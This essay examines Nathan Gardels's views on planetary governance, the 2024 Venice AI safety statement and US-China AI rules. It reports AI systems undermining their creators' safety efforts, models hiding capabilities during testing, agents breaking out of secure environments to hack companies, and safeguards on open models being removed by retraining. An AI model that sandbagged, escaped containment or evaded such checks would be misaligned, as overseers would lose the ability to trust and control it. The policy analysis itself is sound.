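# Nathan Gardels on planetary governance of AI and US-China rivalry

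## Gardels, the Berggruen Institute and the idea of planetary governance

Nathan Gardels is an American editor and essayist who writes about world politics, technology and how societies govern themselves. He is editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine and a co-founder of its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, a private research institute in Los Angeles. Since 2024 he has written repeatedly about artificial intelligence and the US-China contest over it. He argues that the two countries will keep competing but still need some common rules, because certain dangers from AI would cross their borders. He also sees a benefit in AI. He thinks satellites, sensors and computers are giving humans their first real view of the Earth as one connected system. He developed that idea mostly by thinking about climate, and it helps explain his views on governing AI.

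Before he became an editor, Gardels spent four years advising the governor of California on economic affairs, including trade and the Pacific Basin, according to the Berggruen Institute's biographical page, *Nathan Gardels*. From 1983 to 1985 he did policy research in Moscow, Stockholm, Bonn and Beijing, where the People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted him. He has edited *New Perspectives Quarterly*, a journal of ideas and world affairs, since it began in 1985. With Nicolas Berggruen, the Institute's chairman, he wrote *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* (2013) and *Renovating Democracy*.

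In 1986 Gardels went to China with Jerry Brown, by then a former governor of California. In *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, an essay mostly about a recent meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin, Gardels (2026) recalls walking over the border from Hong Kong into Shenzhen, which had hardly any traffic. Their hosts proudly showed them a "tech hub" of near-empty warehouses where scores of unplugged desktop computers gathered dust. Shenzhen now has 20 million people and is home to Huawei and Tencent. The invitation had come from Xi Zhongxun, party chief of the surrounding province and father of Xi Jinping, who had met Brown in California in 1980. In Beijing, Gardels and Brown talked with Hu Qili, the Communist Party's ideology chief, about subjects ranging from Tibetan Buddhism to the aircraft plants that had switched to making refrigerators.

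### The Institute in China

The Berggruen Institute dates from 2010 and has worked in China almost from the start. Its 21st Century Council, a group of former heads of government, Nobel laureates and technology executives, first met in Paris in 2011. Zheng Bijian, a long-time adviser to China's leaders who wrote the doctrine of the country's "peaceful rise", gave the keynote speech. He urged the members to build a community on interests that already converge. Gardels wrote in the Berggruen Institute's *China and the Western Democracies Need to Find Common Ground* (2018) that the Council took this as its "guiding light". Zheng is a member of the Council, and his institute became its partner for conferences in Beijing.

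Xi Jinping met the foreign participants at the first of these, in November 2013, according to CPIFA's *The 21st Century Council Conference Concluded* (2013). CPIFA, a co-sponsor, is the People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which had hosted Gardels thirty years earlier. The Council met Xi again in 2015. In December 2018 it met the premier, Li Keqiang, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Third Understanding China Conference* (2018).

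That same month the Institute established a research center on the campus of Peking University, committing $25.5 million to it and naming AI, gene editing and global governance among its subjects. The Berggruen Institute's *Berggruen China Center at Peking University, Beijing* now lists three programs. One of them, "Ancient Wisdom and Planetary Governance", has run a series of conferences on *tianxia*, the classical Chinese idea of "all under heaven" as a single order. The center has also held a yearly forum on AI ethics with the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* summarizes the third forum, whose speakers included a Tencent researcher on how companies review their own algorithms and a law professor on the limits China's privacy law places on automated profiling. In 2025 the center began a project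 on the "Metaphysics of AI" and moved into a permanent building on the campus (Berggruen Institute, 2025).

Gardels has talked with people whom most American commentators know only from the news, and the organization he co-founded has a stake in staying welcome in Beijing. Both facts matter in weighing what he writes about China. The published record is far from uniformly flattering, though. Noema's *How The World's Most Powerful Leader Thinks*, a first-hand account of the 2013 meeting, combines admiration for Xi's ease and command with a description of arrested anti-corruption critics and intimidated bloggers. In 2018 Gardels wrote of Xi's "personalist rule". The meeting with Li and the opening of the center came later that year, so the Institute evidently kept its access despite criticism of that degree.

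### From globalization to the planetary

The central idea in Gardels's writing on world order comes from his colleagues Jonathan Blake, a political scientist who directs the Institute's planetary program, and Nils Gilman, a historian who is Noema's deputy editor. In *The Third Great Decentering*, Gardels summarizes the thesis of their 2024 book, *Children of a Modest Star*, by contrasting globalization, in which markets, information and technology crossed borders, with the planetary, which "is about borders crossing us".

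Blake explains the slogan in Tectonic's *Defining the Planetary with Jonathan Blake*, a podcast interview. Globalization, in his account, is about people deliberately moving goods, money and themselves. Much else moves around the Earth without anyone intending it, such as carbon compounds, viruses, ocean currents and other species. A government can put a tariff on an import it dislikes, but it has no comparable way to keep out another country's carbon dioxide. Blake and Gilman therefore think the world has failed at climate policy and at pandemics for the same reason, a mismatch between problems that span the Earth and authority divided among 193 states.

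The "decentering" in Gardels's title is the philosophical side of this idea. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the center of the heavens, and Darwin showed that humans, like other species, are a product of natural selection. In Blake and Gilman's account, the concept of the planetary completes the series by showing that humans are part of a living system that they neither stand above nor fully understand.

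Gardels applied these ideas to foreign policy in *Planetary Realism* (2024), his opening plenary at the Institute's Planetary Summit in Venice in November 2024. He contrasted two kinds of realism. Realpolitik, the older school, treats nation-states as the main actors in world affairs and assumes that each will struggle endlessly to secure its own interests against the rest. Gardels argued that when no nation or bloc can remedy a danger alone, the security of each depends on the security of the others, and a policy that ignores this is unrealistic. He called the alternative "Gaiapolitik", after Gaia, a name for the Earth as a self-regulating whole, and defined its aim as a livable planet for everyone.

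He also used "planetary realism" in a second sense, to mean a sober grasp of what is achievable in a world still made up of nations. His example was California. When the United States left the Paris climate agreement during Trump's first term, Governor Brown strengthened the state's ties with Chinese provinces and China's national leadership. The two sides worked on aligning the metrics of their carbon markets so that the markets could one day be joined. Gardels calls this kind of cooperation, between powers that compete elsewhere, a "partnership of rivals".

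In the same speech he acknowledged that politics was moving in the opposite direction. Governments had turned even the shift to clean energy into a contest of national industrial policies. Giorgia Meloni was defending climate policy as a way to create Italian jobs and curb migration, and Viktor Orbán wanted Hungary to prosper from electric vehicles. By the end of the speech, Gardels had partly accepted this "green nationalism", saying it might be the most organic way forward because the nation-state is "the legitimacy framework we have". He seems not to notice how much this concedes, since if countries cut emissions out of national self-interest, the old realism achieves part of what he had expected from the new one.

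### Who would decide what

Some problems may need authority over the whole Earth, but Blake and Gilman reject a world government, partly because the effects of planetary problems are local. A warmer atmosphere can cause fires in one valley and floods in another, and the right response depends on terrain, wealth and local preference.

Instead, they propose planetary subsidiarity. Subsidiarity is the rule that the smallest unit able to deal with a problem adequately should govern it. Applied at every level of government, the rule moves authority over a few matters from the nation-state up to planetary bodies, and over many more down to regions, cities and even neighborhoods.

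The worked example is a proposed Planetary Atmospheric Steward. It would begin as an enlarged version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and would use AI and new sensors to gather knowledge and share it with governments at every level. It would then set binding limits on net greenhouse gas emissions, which the panel cannot do. No government at any level could refuse these limits, but national governments would decide how to handle the political and economic consequences. One might choose a carbon tax and another a market in permits, and each would decide which workers and industries to compensate. Localities would decide the details of implementation, such as bus routes and building codes.

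Blake described the Steward to Tectonic as a climate panel "with teeth". Existing treaties only coordinate what states have chosen to do, and he said the negotiators at Paris in 2015 represented their nations and powerful interests within them. The division of labor is less clear than it looks, because somebody has to allocate the permitted total among countries, and the Steward would have to do it if the targets are to bind anyone. That allocation has been the hardest dispute in climate talks. When his interviewer pointed out that states have armies and the Steward would not, Blake conceded that he had no easy answer on enforcement.

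Blake and Gilman's other model institution is a Planetary Pandemic Agency. It would monitor the places where diseases pass from animals to people, act early to prevent this, and lead the development and distribution of vaccines. In an outbreak, it could declare a planetary emergency and order national and local bodies to activate their defense plans. Scholars who reviewed the book preferred its diagnosis to its proposed institutions. Sluga, Dalby and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable XXVI-24*, credit it with taking the Earth system seriously as a setting for politics, but note many practical questions that Blake and Gilman admit they leave open. Dalby also recalls the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under international control, which was defeated by mutual suspicion between the powers.

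### Gardels's objection, and his answer to it

Gardels admires the scheme but thinks it lacks a foundation. Blake and Gilman argue that these problems need a higher authority, describe what one could look like, and suggest that circumstances may one day create the will to build it. Gardels doubts that the will can arise without three sources of legitimacy. The people under an authority must share a worldview, they must consent, actively or passively, to its broad goals, and the officials who wield its power must remain accountable to those who delegated it. Consent depends on a shared worldview because people who do not agree on what the problem is cannot consent to a goal. Without consent, they have delegated no power for which officials could be held accountable.

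The shared worldview is missing. Climate and pandemics, which Blake and Gilman chose as examples of common problems, are among the issues people disagree about most passionately. Gardels follows the Italian political thinker Antonio Gramsci in holding that civil society must agree before the state can use force legitimately. He adds that a public does not exist until a story creates it. He has seen little progress since. In *Introducing Noema Issue VII*, Gardels (2026) describes humanity as having "no shared ideational framework".

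He applies the same test to China. In his view, a government that bases its legitimacy on performance has a kind of consent as long as it delivers what its official story has led people to expect. That is why the Party makes ideological control its top priority, and why he calls its authority vulnerable when it enforces an old story after circumstances have changed.

The condition may be too strict. Blake's own examples of success are the Montreal Protocol, under which governments and industry phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the eradication of smallpox. Both efforts took place during the Cold War, among states that agreed on very little beyond the danger they faced. Gardels could reply that neither created a standing body with the power to overrule governments. That seems right, and it narrows his objection. His three conditions have real force when applied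 to a permanent authority above rival states, but those states can make a limited bargain without a common worldview.

Gardels answers his own objection with an example from American history. Around 1900 the United States was changing from a rural society into an industrial one, and party machines had captured many of its legislatures. State reformers known as the Progressives introduced the ballot initiative, the referendum and the recall, which let voters make laws and dismiss officials directly. They also put railroads, banks and utilities under commissions of nonpartisan experts, and cities under professional managers. Gardels writes that this pairing eventually spread to national bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration. He and Berggruen had argued in 2013 for the same combination of an informed public that sets the agenda and expert officials who serve it and answer to it.

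He says direct democracy for the whole planet would be unworkable, and he uses the analogy only to show that people have combined consent with expert authority before. The analogy supports little more than that. The Progressives worked inside a country that already had a constitution, national elections, and courts whose rulings people mostly obeyed. They repaired consent and accountability among citizens who already thought of themselves as one people, so their success offers little guidance on how to create a shared worldview where none exists.

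### AI as an instrument of knowledge

Gardels sees technology as part of the best hope for that worldview. He follows the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, who holds that humans know about climate change only because of planetary-scale computation. No single person can observe the whole planet warming, so satellites and sensors must collect the measurements and computers must combine them.

Gardels offers two new examples in *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, an essay dated to November 2025 by the product launches it mentions. The first is Google's Earth AI, a family of models for satellite imagery, population and environment, with an agent built on Gemini that reasons across all of them. A user can make a simple query, such as the highest temperature recorded in New York in a given month. Harder queries combine sources, such as counting the Louisiana hospitals that were in the path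 of severe weather when Hurricane Katrina made landfall. The hardest require forecasts, such as which Indian cities have the most vulnerable people at high risk of flooding on a future date. The second example is Microsoft's Aurora, a model trained on more than a million hours of geophysical data. Its developers reported in *Nature* that it outperforms operational forecasts of air quality, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather, using orders of magnitude less computation.

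Gardels calls these embryonic steps toward what Gilman names planetary sapience, a state in which human, machine and natural intelligence together keep the Earth in balance. The tools are impressive but still a long way from achieving that. A better cyclone forecast can help a coastal city decide when to evacuate, but it does not settle who should burn less coal. Gardels had already made much the same point in his essay on Blake and Gilman, where he wrote that the new awareness of the planet was so far as much a field of contestation as common ground. American companies own both tools, which could intensify that contest.

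In an earlier essay, *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, Gardels recalls a 1989 conversation with the social critic Ivan Illich, who feared that computers would encourage people to manage nature as an administrative system when they should accept limits. Gardels thought this warning should stay "uppermost" in the minds of those who share Bratton's hopes.

In all of this, AI is a tool for understanding a danger. Blake and Gilman's two model agencies deal with climate and disease, and their later work does not appear to have added one for AI. The Institute's Planetary Compendium, an online collection of case studies in planetary governance, would be a natural place for such a proposal. *Rethinking Global Governance with the Planetary Compendium* (Blake and Schulz-Forberg, 2026) discusses many of its cases, from Himalayan glaciers to a digital currency for gorillas in Rwanda, but mentions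 AI only as one of several pressures on democracy. The nearest thing to a proposal for an AI agency is Blake and Gilman's study of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they consider an early form of planetary governance because it can override national sovereignty within one narrow technical field.

The climate model would be hard to transfer to AI for two reasons. First, people can address climate change piecemeal, which Gardels told the Venice audience is its saving grace. A ton of carbon that Guangdong does not emit counts regardless of what Texas does. Precautions against a dangerous AI system do not add up in this way, because nineteen careful developers cannot make up for one reckless one. Second, Blake expects the change he wants to take decades, if not centuries, while AI developers release stronger systems every few months. For an international body on AI, Gardels turned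 instead to a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024.

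## An international body for AI safety: the 2024 Venice statement and the AI summits

The scientists met for three days in early September 2024 at the Casa dei Tre Oci, the Berggruen Institute's house in Venice. It was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which leading Chinese and Western researchers draft joint statements. The Safe AI Forum ran the meeting with the Institute, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account by the forum's parent organization, FAR.AI. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened it. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. So has Geoffrey Hinton, who joined the signatories remotely, as Meaghan Tobin reported for The New York Times. On the second day the scientists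 presented their text to a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

The Institute provided the venue, and its president, Dawn Nakagawa, is among the signatories listed on the organizers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Gardels reported on the meeting in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024), which mentions the venue but not Nakagawa's signature. His praise for the statement's "historic significance" is partly praise for his own organization's work.

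Gardels also overstates how new the Venice statement was. He calls it the "first-ever consensus" among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. Such a good benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. But the first IDAIS statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), had already called AI safety a global public good. It had also asked for registration of powerful models, outside audits and red lines. The Venice statement mainly added proposals for institutions to put such measures into effect.

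That first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, the dates given in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Gardels places it at Bletchley Park, where governments held their own summit about two weeks later. This small error confuses a private gathering of scientists with a meeting of states that could make rules.

### What the scientists proposed

The Venice statement leaves most authority over AI with national governments. Each country would have its own safety authority, and an international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures. These include registration, so that governments know which advanced models exist; disclosure, so that they know what the models can do; and tripwires, which are danger signs chosen in advance that set off an agreed response. The authorities would also arrange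 to report incidents and write contingency plans. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance who took part, explained the need for this system to Tobin by asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves autonomously in six months.

Over time the body could set standards and check that states enforce them at home. Members could then make access to their markets conditional on compliance.

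This body would be much weaker than Blake and Gilman's Planetary Atmospheric Steward, which would set limits that no government could refuse. It is easier to reconcile with Gardels's three conditions of legitimacy, because governments can exchange incident reports without sharing a worldview. The penalty, losing foreign customers, would hurt a small exporting country badly, but it is weaker against the United States and China, which have the largest home markets and the most important developers. The scientists call the body a "critical initial coordination mechanism" and expect states to go further later.

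The second proposal, a Safety Assurance Framework, starts from the red lines that IDAIS drew in Beijing in March 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes several of them, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Others concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving a system's creators. Because a regulator who waited for a model to cross a red line would be too late, the framework adds early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing one.

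The statement gives no numbers, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose that copying a model onto an outside computer without permission takes ten steps, and a government sets the threshold at five. A model that completes two steps in testing is below the threshold and needs only limited testing and evaluation before release. A model that completes six has not crossed the red line, but its developer must submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system has a low probability of causing harm. The developer might argue that the model cannot complete the other four steps, or that safeguards would stop it. If the system is advanced enough, the safety case must also cover the company itself, including who is accountable for safety and whether staff have reason to prioritize it.

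The government could forbid the second developer to train the model further or release it until independent experts approve the safety case. After release, automated checks would keep testing whether the case's assumptions still held, and would shut the model down if someone ran it under conditions the case did not cover. The scientists also want outside auditors to verify a developer's claims before deployment, with access to its staff, systems and records.

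How strictly a model is treated depends on which side of the threshold a test puts it, but according to the statement, testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding". The problem looked worse by July 2025. IDAIS records that at the next dialogue, in Shanghai, the scientists warned that some AI systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. A model that hid its capabilities during testing would be placed below the threshold and get the lighter treatment.

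A more basic difficulty is that the statement calls for "high-confidence" safety cases but also says that the science needed to control advanced systems does not yet exist. If that is right, nobody can honestly write such a case for the most capable models, and the framework would ban them until that science exists. Russell accepted this consequence in 2023, when he said in CHAI's release that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Gardels presents the framework as common ground for regulation and does not mention how much development it might stop.

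The third proposal is a series of global funds for independent research on safety and verification. In Gardels's text, the funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development. An archived version, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), instead has "a significant fraction" of global spending. For safety cases, Gardels's text calls for a transparent and explainable demonstration, while the archived version calls for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, which is harder to supply.

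At Ditchley the scientists had already asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their own research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit work in the same proportion. Companies would not control money in an independent fund, although the Venice statement lists corporations among those who should pay for the funds. If companies became the main contributors, the funds would need strong rules to stay independent of them.

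The other two proposals depend on this research, because without some way to verify claims, the international body would have to rely on its members' own reports. A government needs to confirm a developer's test results without exposing the developer's trade secrets. Later, one state might use similar methods to check another's declarations about large training runs. The statement mentions independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

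### Gardels's comparison with Pugwash

In their Beijing statement, the scientists had credited "international scientific and governmental coordination" with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Gardels gives scientists a larger role in that history. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto calling on scientists from both blocs to warn of the nuclear danger. About thirty of them met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years later. Gardels credits the conferences that followed with influencing the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and three nuclear agreements: the partial ban on nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses. The Pugwash organization received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

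Influence is a fair word, but governments also had other reasons to pursue arms control. The test ban came in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis and after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suited both superpowers because it kept the bomb from other countries. Pugwash probably contributed more to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty than to the other two. Soviet leaders at first found it perverse to argue that missile defenses would speed up the arms race, but years of discussion among scientists helped the idea win support in Moscow.

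Verification also limited what the test ban could cover. The ban applied to explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. An AI training run produces no fallout, and from outside it can look like any other work in a data center. This part of the history supports the Venice statement's request for verification research better than it supports Gardels's emphasis on the standing of scientists.

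AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments owned the weapons and the laboratories that designed them, so they could largely comply with a treaty by giving orders. Most advanced AI is built by private companies, which governments have to bind by law, against the wishes of firms that earn money from each new model and can lobby. Private ownership does have one advantage, because states already inspect banks and drug makers on their own soil and could inspect AI developers the same way, without admitting a rival's officials. The Venice plan takes this approach by starting with domestic authorities.

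Gardels argues that billions in investment by technology companies and security fears in East and West have put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". He thinks only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have a chance of correcting this.

Not all the signatories fit that description. They include Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and a Singaporean government official. Their presence makes the statement more believable on technical questions, but it is hard to present the group as outside the industry it wants to restrain.

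Some evidence suggests that governments have listened to the scientists. Zhang told FAR.AI that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in making policy, though Zhang helped found the series and is hardly neutral. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. It summarizes a closed forum of policy specialists, where participants observed that the risk categories used in international scientific reports on AI safety now appear in Chinese law. Scientists seem to have been better at defining the dangers than at slowing anyone down, and by 2026 Gardels remarked that their warnings were gaining no traction.

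### The summits and the Vatican talk

Gardels's essay does not discuss what governments did at their own summits, and it omits a passage in which the scientists credit the first two, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, with leading states to create national AI safety institutes. The scientists wanted the summits to continue and the institutes to have enough money. The summits continued but achieved less on safety. In Paris in 2025, France gave company leaders a place alongside heads of government, which is close to the imbalance Gardels had complained of. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in 2026, ended with 86 countries issuing a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*.

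In October 2025 Gardels spoke at a Vatican seminar on AI and Catholic social thought. The Berggruen Institute's *Nathan Gardels at Digital Rerum Novarum* summarizes the talk. He called for new global frameworks to manage concentrated technological power and data, and wanted governance of computing capacity and knowledge systems to protect democratic accountability and cultural diversity. He was concerned about monopolies and a world splitting into technological blocs, while the scientists in Venice focused on catastrophic accidents and misuse. An institution that handled one set of problems well might do nothing about the other. The summary describes Gardels's aims but includes no proposal for a particular body.

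### What exists by late 2026

Parts of the safety framework exist, mostly as voluntary measures. Under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, the American government can designate "covered frontier models" and developers may give it up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not specify what officials should evaluate during the 30 days. The order resembles the Venice threshold but lacks the safety case that should follow. The government's AI standards center has separate testing agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California has gone further on one point, with a law on public reporting of AI incidents.

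The research funds have made less visible progress. Singapore brought scientists together in May 2026 to encourage public and private investment in safety research, so that the research "keeps pace with capabilities advancement", according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). It also estimates that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the output of a top-30 national economy. Much of that money buys data centers, but a third of the research budget alone would still probably be more than philanthropists could raise.

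Several organizations now do pieces of the international body's job:

- The UN has a scientific panel of 40 members, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026. Its current mandate covers only one more session.
- Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that no Western country had joined, and thought it offered no clear commitments.
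- A network of government AI institutes works on methods for testing models. UK AISI (2026), the British member, lists ten members, including the United States and the European Union but not China. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced.

None of them has the task of getting both the United States and China to register models and agree on tripwires.

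The scientists made a narrower appeal to states at their fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026. They warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They urged governments to treat this as a common threat and coordinate to prevent it, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The appeal partly resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since rivals can agree to keep a weapon from third parties even if they distrust each other.

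In September 2026 the two governments themselves agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the pressure did not come only from disinterested scientists. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Hadfield's question now has an answer for these two countries, though Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

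## Rules between the United States and China: advance notice of training and the spread of open models

Gardels takes his model for cooperation between quarrelling governments from California's work with China on carbon markets. The Berggruen Institute has backed this work, which involves the markets of Hubei and Guangdong, since 2019, according to its *California China Carbon Market Integration Project*. In such a market, a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits under the cap. A permit from Guangdong could count in California only if both places measured a ton of carbon the same way, so they first needed common metrics. Jerry Brown led the work with Xie Zhenhua, China's top climate negotiator.

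Gardels said in *Planetary Realism* that Brown and Xie's joint institute had brought 200 Chinese climate scientists to San Francisco in 2024. The current governor, Gavin Newsom, had gone to Beijing and said that "divorce is not an option". Joining the markets was still only a hope, but the two sides had built a working relationship and made progress on shared measurements. These results are modest, but the relationship survived a trade war and an American exit from the Paris agreement.

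The phrase "partnership of rivals" overstates how much of this carries over to AI. California has some power over AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. But Washington controls chip exports and military use, and a governor cannot sign a treaty. A Chinese province is very unlikely to promise foreigners anything about a frontier model without Beijing's approval.

As in climate policy, officials who cannot agree on a limit for AI may still agree on how to measure a model's abilities. A common test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would be the counterpart of a common way to count carbon. AI test results are more sensitive than a province's emissions data, though, because a detailed report shows a rival what a model can do.

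### What Gardels asked Eric Schmidt

In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, published in Noema in May 2024, Gardels interviewed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt had chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, which urged the country to go all out to stay ahead of China, but he had also worked with Henry Kissinger to set up a high-level group in which both countries would discuss AI's dangers. Gardels asked him where the two countries should compete, where they should cooperate, and why.

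Schmidt mostly answered the part about cooperation. He said both countries had reason to worry about AI in nuclear command systems and in biological and cyber attacks. China had an additional worry, because chatbots can produce text that Chinese censors forbid. He was taking part in informal talks that dealt mainly with biological and cyber threats. Systems that improve themselves were not yet being discussed, because "we don't understand them". Neither side had an actionable proposal to consider, and he expected treaties to be very difficult.

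Gardels also asked whether governments must regulate before AI reaches a capability nobody wants. Schmidt replied that governments were mostly doing the right thing by setting up institutes to measure and monitor the strongest models. He expected no trouble from well-managed Western developers, which answer to shareholders and can be sued. Gardels observed that this put the danger outside the West. He then asked whether Schmidt trusted companies to be transparent with regulators who had far less money and talent. Schmidt pointed to private verification firms that would use AI systems to check other AI systems, because people would not know what to ask a model that had discovered something new.

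His confidence in Western companies now looks misplaced. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites a string of cases by September 2026 in which AI agents, including Google's, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Lawsuits also come after harm, and Gardels had asked about acting before it.

Gardels asked whether Schmidt agreed with keeping the most powerful chips from China, and Schmidt did not object. He explained that a developer can train a large model on slower chips by using more of them, so the controls are in effect a "cost tax" that delays China without stopping it. He was much more worried about the spread of open models.

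### The no-surprise rule

Schmidt's one concrete proposal was that each side should have to tell the other before it trains "something that's completely new on the AI frontier". He called this a no-surprise rule and said little about how it would work.

Companies train the models, so Google or Alibaba would have to give advance notice to its own government, which would then notify the other. The United States lacks the first step. The order Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to share a model shortly before release, after training has ended. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese models go through a government review before public release, but that review may also come after training.

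Then someone has to define "completely new". A threshold based on the amount of computing is the simplest, because a developer knows the figure in advance. But it would cover a routine enlargement of an old model and could miss a small experiment with a dangerous new method. A threshold based on capabilities would relate more directly to what people fear, but developers discover many capabilities only by testing a model after training it.

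Schmidt did not say how either side would notice a breach. He compared the rule to the tracking of ballistic missiles, which the major powers follow in flight so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, but a training run gives off no comparable signal. The breach would be obvious if a company released a startling model without notice, but if it kept the model for its own use, the other side might learn of it only from a spy or a disaffected employee.

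Giving notice also has drawbacks, since it shows a rival's intelligence service where to look and may lead the rival to hurry. Governments would accept the rule only if they feared being surprised more than they valued surprising the other side.

### The Open Skies comparison

Gardels suggested as a precedent an Open Skies arrangement between the Americans and the Soviets that "created transparency of nuclear deployments" during the Cold War. Schmidt agreed, but no such arrangement existed during the Cold War. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, and the Soviet Union refused. Governments signed an Open Skies Treaty only in 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

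The limited transparency between the superpowers came mainly from spying. American U-2 aircraft began photographing Soviet territory without permission in 1956, and reconnaissance satellites followed in 1960. In the arms agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The two countries began inspecting each other's missile sites only under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Gardels is right that the superpowers needed to know each other's arsenals before they could limit them, but for a long time they gathered that information without each other's consent.

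Schmidt's missile example is the better precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce missile tests that would fly beyond their own territory toward the other. In 1988 they extended this to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles, with at least 24 hours' notice. This no-surprise rule was easy to keep because each side would have seen the launch anyway. The United States and China could not independently check each other's notices of AI training runs until someone develops the verification methods that the Venice scientists asked for.

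### Open models and influence

Gardels's July 2026 essay, *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, is built around a talk to Hollywood filmmakers by Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at Baidu. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model has learned, so that anyone can download and run the models. The leading American companies keep their weights private and only let customers send prompts.

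Ng called publishing models openly a "brilliant move". It spreads knowledge quickly among Chinese companies, and he credited it with much of their progress. It also wins users abroad. In Africa, he said, people have adopted DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models far more widely than American ones. Ng compared this reach to Hollywood's, because a model's answer about Tiananmen Square in 1989 will reflect the values of the country that built it. And as more companies build software on Chinese models, America loses some of its ability to shape the technology.

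According to Graylin, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 derivative models from them. Cursor, an American coding company, presented a model as its own that turned out to be an altered version of China's Kimi. But Graylin thinks Chinese companies release their models openly for commercial reasons, Alibaba to sell cloud services and DeepSeek to attract researchers. Alibaba is already debating whether openness costs it too much revenue. The soft power China gains from open models may therefore be largely a by-product, and it could shrink if the companies stopped releasing them.

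Ng's other example was the White House, which had recently cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and restored it after a review. Ng said this showed the world that America could "yank access to AI technology", which drove other governments toward models that nobody can take away. He offered no figures on how many switched, but the incentive is plausible. The ability to cut off a closed model is useful if the model proves dangerous, but it also makes foreign governments hesitate to depend on one.

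Gardels then turns to the danger of open models, and this part of the essay is in tension with Ng's warning. If openness wins influence, a government that delays a release loses some of that influence, and the United States would publish stronger open models of its own if it heeded Ng. Gardels quotes Schmidt's 2024 remedy of giving open models safeguards that "evil people" cannot remove. Developers usually create such safeguards by having people rate a model's answers and training the model toward the ones they prefer. This training only changes the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can train them again. Researchers have repeatedly removed the safeguards from open models this way at little cost.

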